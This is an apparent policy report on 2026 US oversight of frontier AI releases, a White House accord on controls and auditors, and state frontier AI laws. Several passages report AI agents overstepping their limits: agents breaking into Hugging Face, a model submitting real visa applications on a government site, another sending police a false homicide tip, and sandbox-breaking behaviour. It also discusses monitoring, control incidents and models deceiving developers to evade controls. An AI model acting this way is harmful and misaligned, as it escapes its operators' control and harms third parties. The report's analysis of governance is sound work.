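On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a public launch. CAISI had tested the models, and OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Reuters' *OpenAI gets US approval for broad GPT-5.6 rollout, Axios reports* (2026) described this as approval by the Commerce Department, but Reuters could not verify the story. Two days later, Smillie's *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* (2026) provided better evidence, reporting that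 OpenAI itself said it had received a green light from government leadership.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. That day, Altman said the company had made "many changes" during talks with officials, including Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did not say what the changes were, so outsiders cannot tell whether the delay made the models safer.

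### Gold Eagle and the partner lists

On 17 July CNBC reported that the government would decide which organisations got early access to frontier models. It cited two people familiar with the matter, one of whom said that a programme called Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge. Anthropic and OpenAI had been choosing the members of Project Glasswing and Daybreak themselves. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* says these membership lists would now need explicit government approval.

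The White House (2026) launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws, on 14 July. It collects vulnerability reports, coordinates checks on them, and tells defenders which flaws to fix first. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) traces it to section 2(d) of EO 14409 and describes industry participation as voluntary. The announcement gives it no role in choosing who may use a model.

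The CNBC account is still plausible. The law firm Steptoe lists the National Cyber Director as a member of the clearinghouse, and his office helped make the GPT-5.6 request. Officials who decide which flaws to fix first also have an interest in which defenders get the models that find them. But membership in the clearinghouse gives them no legal power over a company's customer list. Section 3(b) of the order is more relevant, since it lets developers choose partners together with the government if they wish. Webull's *Trump Administration Seeks Control* reported only that Gold Eagle "could" let the White House make these decisions, a more careful claim than The Next Web's.

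Later events do not clearly confirm the prediction. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in November Anthropic let organisations apply for the model through its own verification programmes, and that business customers outside the cybersecurity programme could use it through a security product. This looks more like a company choosing its customers than a government approving each one, although officials may have influenced the programmes' rules.

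### The White House's reply

A White House official rejected CNBC's account. The Next Web quoted the official as saying that companies take part voluntarily and that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases". Quartz (2026) carried a fuller version of the reply, in which the official added that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". Ten days earlier, an official had made the same argument to Axios about GPT-5.6, saying that "no such permission is required or granted".

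The official was right that the law required no permission. OpenAI could have launched GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June without breaking any rule that the government has identified. But the official gave Axios a poor reason for this, saying that EO 14409 bars mandatory licensing when the order only declines to authorise it.

The claim that the government granted no permission is harder to accept. Officials issued no permit, and a permit would have had no legal effect. But they gave OpenAI what the company called a green light, after a period in which they reportedly approved its customers too. A week earlier, Lutnick had used the word "approve" about Claude Fable 5.

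OpenAI had planned an open launch. After the government's request, it launched to about 20 companies, and the public waited 13 more days. OpenAI made the final decision each time, but officials changed both the date and the list of customers, so the claim that timing and scope rested "entirely" with the company does not fit the facts.

### How a request can work like an order

A government request carries more weight when the government can punish a refusal. In June 2026 the Commerce Department had just shown that it could take a model off the market within hours by sending a letter on a Friday evening. The government also buys AI services. OpenAI had a Pentagon contract to supply AI for classified systems, while the Pentagon was trying to exclude Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Other agencies can open investigations, which are expensive even for a company that has done nothing wrong.

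A developer can have good reason to accept a delay even if officials never mention these powers and don't intend to use them. Suppose officials request a 14-day delay, and the developer expects that an export order, if one followed a refusal, would keep its model off the market for 60 days. If lost days are all that matter, the developer should accept the delay when it thinks the chance of an order after a refusal is above 14/60, or about 23%. It may accept at a lower chance, because it could also lose contracts and goodwill by refusing.

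The Center for American Progress argues that the controls on Anthropic put pressure on OpenAI, calling them an "implicit threat" to every later model. It says OpenAI certainly took note of them. OpenAI very likely did, but that does not show it would otherwise have refused to delay. A company might agree to a short delay because it shares the government's worries, wants help from classified testing, or hopes to shape the permanent rules. OpenAI said it was working with the administration on a "repeatable process" for future releases.

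Several kinds of evidence could show whether OpenAI was coerced or cooperated willingly. The text of the request, or notes of Altman's conversation with Lutnick, might show whether anyone mentioned export controls or contracts. Internal launch plans would show how far OpenAI departed from what it wanted. Records of the partner list would also help, since a company that kept a customer over officials' objections was probably free to disagree. The best evidence would be a developer that refused a request and launched without being penalized, but no such case is publicly known. If former White House AI adviser David Sacks was right that Anthropic declined to fix or withdraw Fable, that is the nearest example of a refusal, and the export order followed it.

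From what is known, the early briefings look cooperative, but the limit of about 20 approved companies looks like a concession under pressure. No one has produced evidence of an explicit threat.

### The argument over the requests

Altman's position changed between June and July. In June he told employees that a limited rollout was "not our preferred long term model". On launch day in July he called government testing good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick", and said he expected the next release to go more smoothly. He had reason to be polite to officials who would see his next model, but his conditions were reasonable. The GPT-5.6 review was arguably quick but neither understandable nor fair, since the government had published neither its criteria nor the changes it asked for.

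Sacks, who had earlier defended the government's account of the Fable dispute, objected to the restrictions on competitive grounds. He wrote that the United States was abandoning its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which matched or beat GPT-5.6 and Fable on at least one independent benchmark. Sacks then warned that other countries would not follow American rules.

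This objection matters for safety as well as for business. A limited preview gives defenders a head start only if attackers can't already use an equally capable model. Axios reported on two security evaluations that found Chinese systems had caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity. If the evaluations were right, keeping GPT-5.6 from the public for two weeks provided very little protection.

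Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said the country had been under an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, "with no consistent rules or firm boundaries on state power or public transparency". A request is not legally a license, but Ball was right about the missing rules. OpenAI had no published standard to meet, no deadline to rely on and no way to appeal. Mark Pincus, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supported clear regulation but said it was "hard to build when there's a moving target".

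Defenders of the request pointed to the model's capabilities. A source told Axios that the government had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure of the safeguards. OpenAI's own tests partly support the comparison with Mythos. On ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, Sol was competitive with an earlier Mythos model while producing about a third as much text. Dan Shipper, who runs the AI subscription service Every, called government involvement "super important" as long as it balanced safety with broad access. Even the Center for American Progress accepted that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

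The case for a one-off 13-day delay is fairly strong, because the risk is of a new kind and there is no finished framework for handling it. The case for delay weakens each time officials repeat the request without publishing what a developer must do to satisfy them.

### GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5.1

There is little public evidence that US evaluators tested every major model launched after GPT-5.6, although a senior US official said in September that American testing was the policy for "every new frontier model". Most of the confirmed government testing was British.

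OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Some cybersecurity customers got it that day, and other paying customers were to follow, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI had also released GPT-5.6 in phases, but it presented the Astra launch in terms of its own safeguards, which it had strengthened after its agents broke into Hugging Face. No government request to stagger the launch has become public. It is unclear how long the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release test of Astra took, whether CAISI also tested the model, or whether OpenAI waited for any test results.

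Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, for approved partners only. Kelly reported that the company withheld the model from the British institute but gave access to similar US entities, which the report did not name. Teresa Carlson, Anthropic's head of public sector work, said the company had "worked very closely with the White House" to release its models as quickly as possible, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government*. Her remark does not establish whether the White House could have delayed the launch.

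### Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra

In November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model. Help Net Security names three outside testers that examined the model before release: the UK institute, Frontier Design and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. None of them is a US agency. The blogger thezvi writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR tested an early version that was better at AI research than the released model.

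OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November without a staggered preview. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reported that users on several paid plans could use it the same day. OpenAI had rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own safety framework, a level GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached.

OpenAI told TRT Haber that the UK institute had tested a pre-release version (*OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini*, in Turkish). The institute had spent five months building a simulated company network and expected no model released in 2026 to break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

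The tested version lacked the public model's guardrails against cyberattacks. The institute published the result on 1 December, two weeks after the launch. OpenAI may have known the result earlier but has not said whether the launch depended on it.

OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 for 13 days at the government's request. Five months later, it released GPT-6.2 Astra, a model far better at hacking, to its paying customers in a single day. US officials may have tested Astra privately and found its safeguards good enough, which would fit Altman's prediction of a smoother process. They may also have made no request at all. Neither the administration nor OpenAI has publicly said what happened.

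## The White House accord of September 2026: internal controls and outside auditors

On 29 September 2026, between the launches of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on how developers should check their own models. None of the companies promised to seek permission before releasing a model or to let the government test it first.

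The signatories differ from the companies that have testing agreements with CAISI. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but are not among CAISI's five partners. Microsoft is one of the five, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting and did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

### The four undertakings

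The 308-word accord sets out four "layers of controls and audits". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text.

Each company will first set up internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, meaning whether they behave as intended. The monitoring covers training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July.

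An internal team will then check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator will also assess the same controls. An independent committee of the board of directors will receive reports from all these people and make sure the company deals with what they find.

Suppose a developer has a rule barring models in training from the open internet. The controls are the software that blocks the connection and the logs that record each attempt. The internal team tries to get a model past the block and finds a gap. The external auditor examines the logs and confirms that two models have already used the gap. The board committee reads both reports and asks whether engineers have closed it. Even if they have not, the company can release the model without breaking any of the four undertakings.

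The accord leaves many of the details to the companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. Under the undertakings, the auditor reports its findings to the board, not to the government or the public.

### Legal force

The accord is not legally enforceable. Trump called it "morally binding", and its text commits the companies to the controls "[r]egardless of whether this is required". The text adds that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

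A company that lied about its audits could still get into legal trouble. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against AI companies that deceive consumers, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The firm was writing in August about biased answers from chatbots, but the same law could plausibly apply to a developer that falsely told customers an auditor had checked its controls. It would not apply to a company that openly abandoned the accord, because that company would not have deceived anyone.

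### The dates agreed in December

On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of all six companies to set dates. Reuters (2026) quoted a White House statement describing the results.

| Deadline | What the companies will do | How firmly the White House put it |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | They "agreed" |
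| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | They "agreed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | They "committed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord | They "will aim to" |

The auditors are due a month before the standards, so they may have little to audit against at first, although they could help write the standards. The board committees are due to meet by the same day as the standards, so their first review may show only that controls exist on paper, and evidence of whether the controls work will take longer to collect.

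None of the deadlines is tied to a launch, so a company could release a new model on 15 December, before hiring an auditor, and still meet the timetable. But the dates make the accord easier to check, because from 1 January anyone can ask the six companies who their auditors are.

### The task force under Jay Clayton

The officials at that meeting belonged to the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump set up on 4 October. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* names three vice chairs: Emil Michael of the Pentagon, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

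The group adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), this started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. That period would end on 12 February 2027. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, lead a working group on the accord. The task force also commissioned a report on AI risks from the President's science advisers. According to the White House, attendees did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

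The task force can make recommendations to the President, but there is no sign that it can approve or block a model. The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the new task force will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI and deal with Clayton's group on the department's behalf. Its prosecutors can enforce existing laws, but breaking a promise in the accord is not an offence.

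### The demand for incident reports

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unrequested actions on outside websites. In one test, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer 2026) counts 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. In July another model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic noticed in late September and in early October told the police, who criticised the delay.

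The task force responded the same day. Officials said they were now requiring companies to notify affected parties and deal with security incidents involving their models, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. In a statement, they described notification and repair as "not optional" and "a critical national security obligation". The task force warned that it would not tolerate late notification.

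No federal statute appears to support this demand. Tech Policy Press' *Why Trump's AI EO Will Be DOA in Court* points out, about an earlier order, that even a formal executive order does not by itself bind the public. A task force statement has less legal weight than an executive order. The statement specifies no penalties, according to the Polish news report *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* from RMF24.

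The task force's plans also suggest that companies do not yet have a general duty to report. Its charter reportedly proposes examining whether the law should require AI companies to notify the government of breaches, hacks and attempts to bypass safeguards. On 17 October, eight days after the statement, Clayton cited the visa applications as a reason to consider mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

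Clayton has argued that consumer-protection and product-liability law can already deal with harm from AI, but those laws mainly determine who is responsible for the harm and do not create a general duty to report every incident to the government. Some states require incident reports, although GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that Californian officials said the Hugging Face break-in fell below their state's threshold. The President could perhaps create a federal reporting duty under the Defense Production Act, as Biden did in 2023, but the task force does not appear to have relied on that Act.

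A developer would still be unwise to ignore the demand. The officials who made it include the head of the FTC, which is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over possible dangers to consumers. The Commerce Department also showed in June that it can restrict a model quickly.

On 16 October NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while training or testing AI agents. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without instructions, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's limits. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains that a control incident originates in the AI system, whereas an ordinary cyberattack targets a computer system. If a hacker tricks the agent into misbehaving, the agencies do not treat the hacker's instructions as a control incident. The visa applications appear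 to fit the definition, because nobody told the model to use the live website.

The agencies also want to hear about near misses, which could reveal a weakness before it causes harm. Hoefer points out that a candid report of what failed and when the engineers knew would help prevent the next incident, but would also help anyone suing the company. Congress could limit how courts use such reports, but the task force cannot do that with a statement, so companies have a reason to write cautiously.

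### An audit and a model test compared

The accord relies on auditors to examine a company's controls, while CAISI tests the models themselves. The two kinds of examination find different problems.

| | Audit under the accord | Government test before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Do the company's controls work as intended? | What can the model do, and how well do its safeguards hold? |
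| Timing | During training and deployment, with no fixed frequency | Usually in the weeks before release |
| Who picks the examiner | The company | The government, if the company agrees to the test |
| Who receives the results | The board committee | The developer and parts of the government |
| Power to stop a launch | None | None |

An audit should find problems like the visa applications. A tester who asked the model questions about hacking or chemistry would have had no reason to discover that a practice form sometimes failed to load, or that the model could then reach the live website. An auditor who examined the test environment might have found the open connection. An auditor could also have asked why Anthropic took about two months to notice the message to the Philadelphia police.

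A test is better than an audit at finding out what a model can do. In June an unnamed US official said that Anthropic's Mythos had found vulnerabilities in highly secure government systems within hours during an exercise with intelligence agencies, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The official added that this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time. An auditor could have confirmed that every control at Anthropic was working without learning that Mythos could find such vulnerabilities.

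The accord allows for an "auditor or evaluator", and an evaluator might test a model's safeguards by attacking them, much as CAISI does. But a company would also have an external auditor by 31 December if it hired a firm that mostly reads policies and interviews staff.

An examiner the company hires may also be reluctant to displease it. Graham Steele, a former assistant secretary at the Treasury, told the Associated Press that both internal teams and outside evaluators can come under undue pressure. Listed companies also pay the accountants who audit their books, but federal law requires those audits and a public board inspects the larger audit firms. The accord has no equivalent, though Illinois law requires audits of frontier developers. The developer does not pay CAISI's staff, but they depend on it for early access to the model and answer to a department led by a member of the President's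 cabinet.

### The dispute over self-policing

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord a "significant positive step" that should give people more confidence that AI will work as intended, and described it as a starting point for industry-wide standards. Trump said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing". Clayton said the approach keeps the government informed without "holding people back", and has argued that it would be unwise for the United States to slow down while other countries continue developing the technology. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that Clayton compared the task to the early years of aviation, when the government promoted both flying and safety. Aviation is a poor example for defending voluntary rules, because federal law requires government certification of aircraft.

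There is some evidence that the companies are acting on their promises. In October OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and Anthropic said it was bringing in independent evaluators. Company staff can also see logs and unfinished models that a government tester may never see.

David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, told the Associated Press that the accord was "no substitute for hard law" and left the companies a great deal of freedom. He said new generations of models now arrive weeks apart and that he expected very serious safety challenges soon. OpenAI had just dismissed three researchers, who said that "fear and unclear rules" were holding back safety work. The company said it had fired them for breaking clear policies on sensitive information. The accord contains no protection for internal team members who bring the board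 bad news.

Sarah Myers West, a former FTC adviser who co-directs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said self-regulation had consistently failed. She added that the voluntary commitments companies made under President Biden at least included specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports, which this accord lacks.

Robinson's point about speed can also be used to argue against a statute, since detailed rules on testing might be out of date within months. But Congress could meet his objection without writing the technical details. It could require the controls, team, auditor and board committee that the companies have already promised, and penalize any company that lacks them. That would turn the accord into a legal duty to undergo audits, but developers would still decide when to release a model.

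## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three states have made some of the promises in the White House accord legally binding. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three require developers to publish a report on each new frontier model by the day they release it and to tell the state about serious incidents, but none requires developers to get the state's consent.

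Much of the wording in the three laws is identical. New York replaced much of its original text with California's (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). Illinois, however, became the first state to require an annual outside audit when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

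### Which developers the laws cover

All three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's 2023 order. The total includes operations used for any later fine-tuning or other major changes, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about a new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk. The heavier duties and the main fines apply only to large developers, so a start-up with little revenue and a very powerful model has legal duties but faces no matching fine under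 these laws.

The laws focus on "catastrophic risk", which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

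| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| State body that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |
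| Report on each new model | By release | By release | By release |
| Disclosure statement about the company | None | Before developing, deploying or operating a model | Before developing, deploying or operating a model |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Every year |
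| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who sues for the fine | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

### Publishing a report is not asking for consent

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* contains the main duties in SB 53. A developer must publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new frontier model or a substantially changed version of an existing one. The report gives the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved and the other steps it took to follow its own safety rules. The developer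 can include all this in a system card.

New York and Illinois have the same rule. In Illinois the risk summaries must also be in a machine-readable format.

A developer meets this duty by publishing a report on its own website. It can release the model to customers at the same time, without first sending the report to an official or waiting for a reply. The laws set no safety standard that the results must meet. A developer could truthfully report that its model gives dangerous help with chemical weapons and that its safeguards often fail, and the state could not use the transparency rule to stop the launch. Customers, journalists and other authorities would still get an early warning from the report, and the developer could be fined for lying in it.

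The duty can arise before the public launch. "Deploying" a model means making it available to a third party for use, so a preview for 20 business customers, like the one OpenAI held for GPT-5.6, would normally count. Giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation does not count, so a developer can give a model to CAISI for testing without publishing anything.

### A filing that resembles a licence

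Section 1428 of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* comes closest to requiring a licence. It bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid their share of the office's costs. Section 18 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is almost identical.

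Under that wording, a launch is lawful only if the developer has filed the statement. The statement describes the company rather than the model, listing the developer's names and addresses, its major owners and three people whom officials can contact. Officials decide on the form and can ask for more information, but neither law lets them reject a statement because a model is dangerous.

A developer depends on officials in one small way, because it cannot pay its share until they have calculated the amount. Neither law covers what happens if the officials are late.

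The penalty is also mild. After notice and a hearing, officials can charge a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file, plus any unpaid share. The daily charges for a full year would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company the duty covers. Neither law mentions a power to take an unregistered company's model offline.

New York's office can also make rules. The law lets it consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", such as requiring developers to send it their safety frameworks. A rule that made developers wait for approval would be hard to fit within that wording.

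### Rules that developers write for themselves

California and New York require large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework", a document that explains how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies and how it reviews those safeguards before deployment. In Illinois this duty starts on 1 January 2028.

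The developer must also follow its framework. If it commits there not to release a model that can help build a biological weapon until certain safeguards work, releasing the model without them breaks the law. This is the strongest limit on releases in the three laws, and it depends on what the developer chose to write.

A company can also rewrite its framework without anyone's agreement, though it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A developer under pressure to launch could therefore lower its own standard first, and the state could not reject the new one. Eventual disclosure may discourage some companies from doing this. Vague promises are safer for a company than specific ones, so the rule may also reward developers that commit themselves to less.

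### The ban that New York removed

New York's original bill, which the legislature passed in June 2025, went further. It prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The bill defined this as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused in specified ways such as through a weapon of mass destruction.

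Even that would not have been a licensing regime, because the developer would have judged the risk itself and released the model without asking anyone's permission. If the Attorney General disagreed, she would have had to prove in court that the risk was unreasonable. But it would have set a legal standard for the model itself, in addition to rules about paperwork and conduct.

According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026. The amendment repealed and replaced the original article. The final text does not ban releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Instead, it includes a statement of intent that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care", and it requires developers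 to publish risk assessments.

The original version was due to take effect on 19 March, the ninetieth day after it became law. On a strict count, it was in force for about a week before the amendment postponed the whole law to 2027, though nobody appears to have enforced it.

The amendment also cut the maximum fines by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can cost a developer up to $1 million, instead of $10 million, and a later one up to $3 million, instead of $30 million.

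A ban on releasing models that pose an "unreasonable" risk would have covered the case that disclosure handles worst, in which a company knows its model is dangerous, admits it and releases it anyway. A developer could reasonably have objected that "unreasonable" has no exact threshold for a new kind of software, and that a court would rule only after the company had spent heavily on a launch, but courts routinely apply similar standards in negligence cases. The final law leaves duties under other laws intact, so people harmed by a model could still try to sue.

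### Duties after the launch

Large developers must send the state a summary, usually every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This applies even if a company keeps a model for its own staff and never releases it. The summaries are confidential in New York and Illinois.

All three laws require developers to report a "critical safety incident". In New York and Illinois the definition covers:

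- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to model weights, if it causes death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

The threshold is high. If a spy steals a model's weights and nobody is hurt, the theft does not meet the first definition.

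New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report a qualifying incident, starting when they have enough facts to reasonably believe that it has happened. California allows 15 days from discovery. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

### Audits and the people who carry them out

The Illinois law requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the work to take place on its premises and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer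 must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The auditor does not certify that a model is safe. A developer can also release a new model without waiting for an audit, so a company audited each March could release three models before the next one. The Illinois audit is still stronger than the audit in the White House accord, because a company that skips it faces a fine and the public sees part of the result.

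California took a different approach in two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, lets the state designate "independent verification organisations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. By 1 January 2028 the Government Operations Agency must set out how organisations apply, the criteria for designating them, and how to suspend any that have a conflict of interest or mislead the state. In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Senator Jerry McNerney's office called the framework the first of its kind in the nation.

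The law does not require anyone to hire a verifier or undergo an audit "as a condition of developing, deploying, or operating" an AI system in California, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). It also makes clear that the state does not endorse any model.

A developer may still want an audit to help defend against lawsuits. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that the company had an audit under the state's standards is relevant evidence, but it does not decide the case.

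The second law, AB 1405, covers auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date unregistered people may not offer, sell or conduct the audits the law covers. Registered auditors must meet standards of independence, and the state can remove them for violations. Developers can still release a model without hiring an auditor.

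### A launch in February 2027

A hypothetical developer had $2 billion in revenue in 2026, does business in all three states, and has trained a new model with 3 × 10^26 operations. It gives 20 business customers a preview of the model on 8 February 2027 and releases it to everyone on 22 February. The preview counts as deployment, so the developer must meet its duties by 8 February.

| State | By 8 February 2027 | Afterwards |
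|---|---|---|
| California | Publish and follow a framework; publish the transparency report with risk summaries | Send summaries on internal use every three months; report serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger; review the framework every year |
| New York | File the disclosure statement and pay its share; publish and follow a framework; publish the transparency report with risk summaries | Send summaries every three months; report incidents within 72 hours or 24 hours; review the framework every year; renew the statement within two years |
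| Illinois | File the disclosure statement and pay the fee; publish the transparency report with machine-readable summaries | Send summaries every three months; report incidents within 72 hours or 24 hours; renew the statement within a year; publish a framework and begin annual audits from 1 January 2028 |

The company can write one framework and one transparency report for all three states, provided it follows the strictest version of each rule. In Illinois, the 2027 report must summarise assessments made under a framework, although the state does not require the framework itself until 2028. The company will already have one for California. If it has been using the model internally since November, some of its quarterly summaries may also be due before the launch.

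Suppose the company's tests find that the model can guide a user through most of a cyberattack on a power grid. If the company includes this result in its report and has set up the extra monitoring its framework requires for release, it can launch on 8 February without breaking any of the three laws. If it hides the result, it risks a fine in each state. But $1 million is only about four and a half hours of its revenue, so the company may worry more about damage to its reputation and lawsuits from victims than about the fines.

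### The federal effort to displace state laws

President Trump wants a national policy to replace many state rules on AI. On 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed RAISE, he issued the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It directed the Attorney General to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Secretary to identify state laws that the administration considered too burdensome. It also told agencies to consider withholding some federal grants from states with such laws, and the President's advisers to draft a bill for Congress. Peltz and Lawrence (2025), in *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law*, advised New York businesses that month to watch the debate over pre-emption, in which federal law displaces state law.

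The order did not repeal any state law, and it could not have. Under Article VI of the Constitution, state law gives way to the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties, but not to a president's policy alone. An order or an agency's regulation can override state law if it carries out a power that Congress has granted, but this order did not rest on a general AI statute. A developer that failed to publish its transparency report in California in 2026 could not have used the order as a defence.

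Withholding grants would pressure a state without changing its law, but the administration would also need authority from Congress to withhold them, as in the San Francisco case.

To have a state law struck down in court, the federal government has to show that it conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution. The Justice Department set up its task force in January 2026. In April, xAI sued Colorado over a law on discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending. The department joined the case on xAI's side, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. That argument has little bearing on a duty to publish risk assessments. No court appears to have blocked the frontier laws in California, New York or Illinois.

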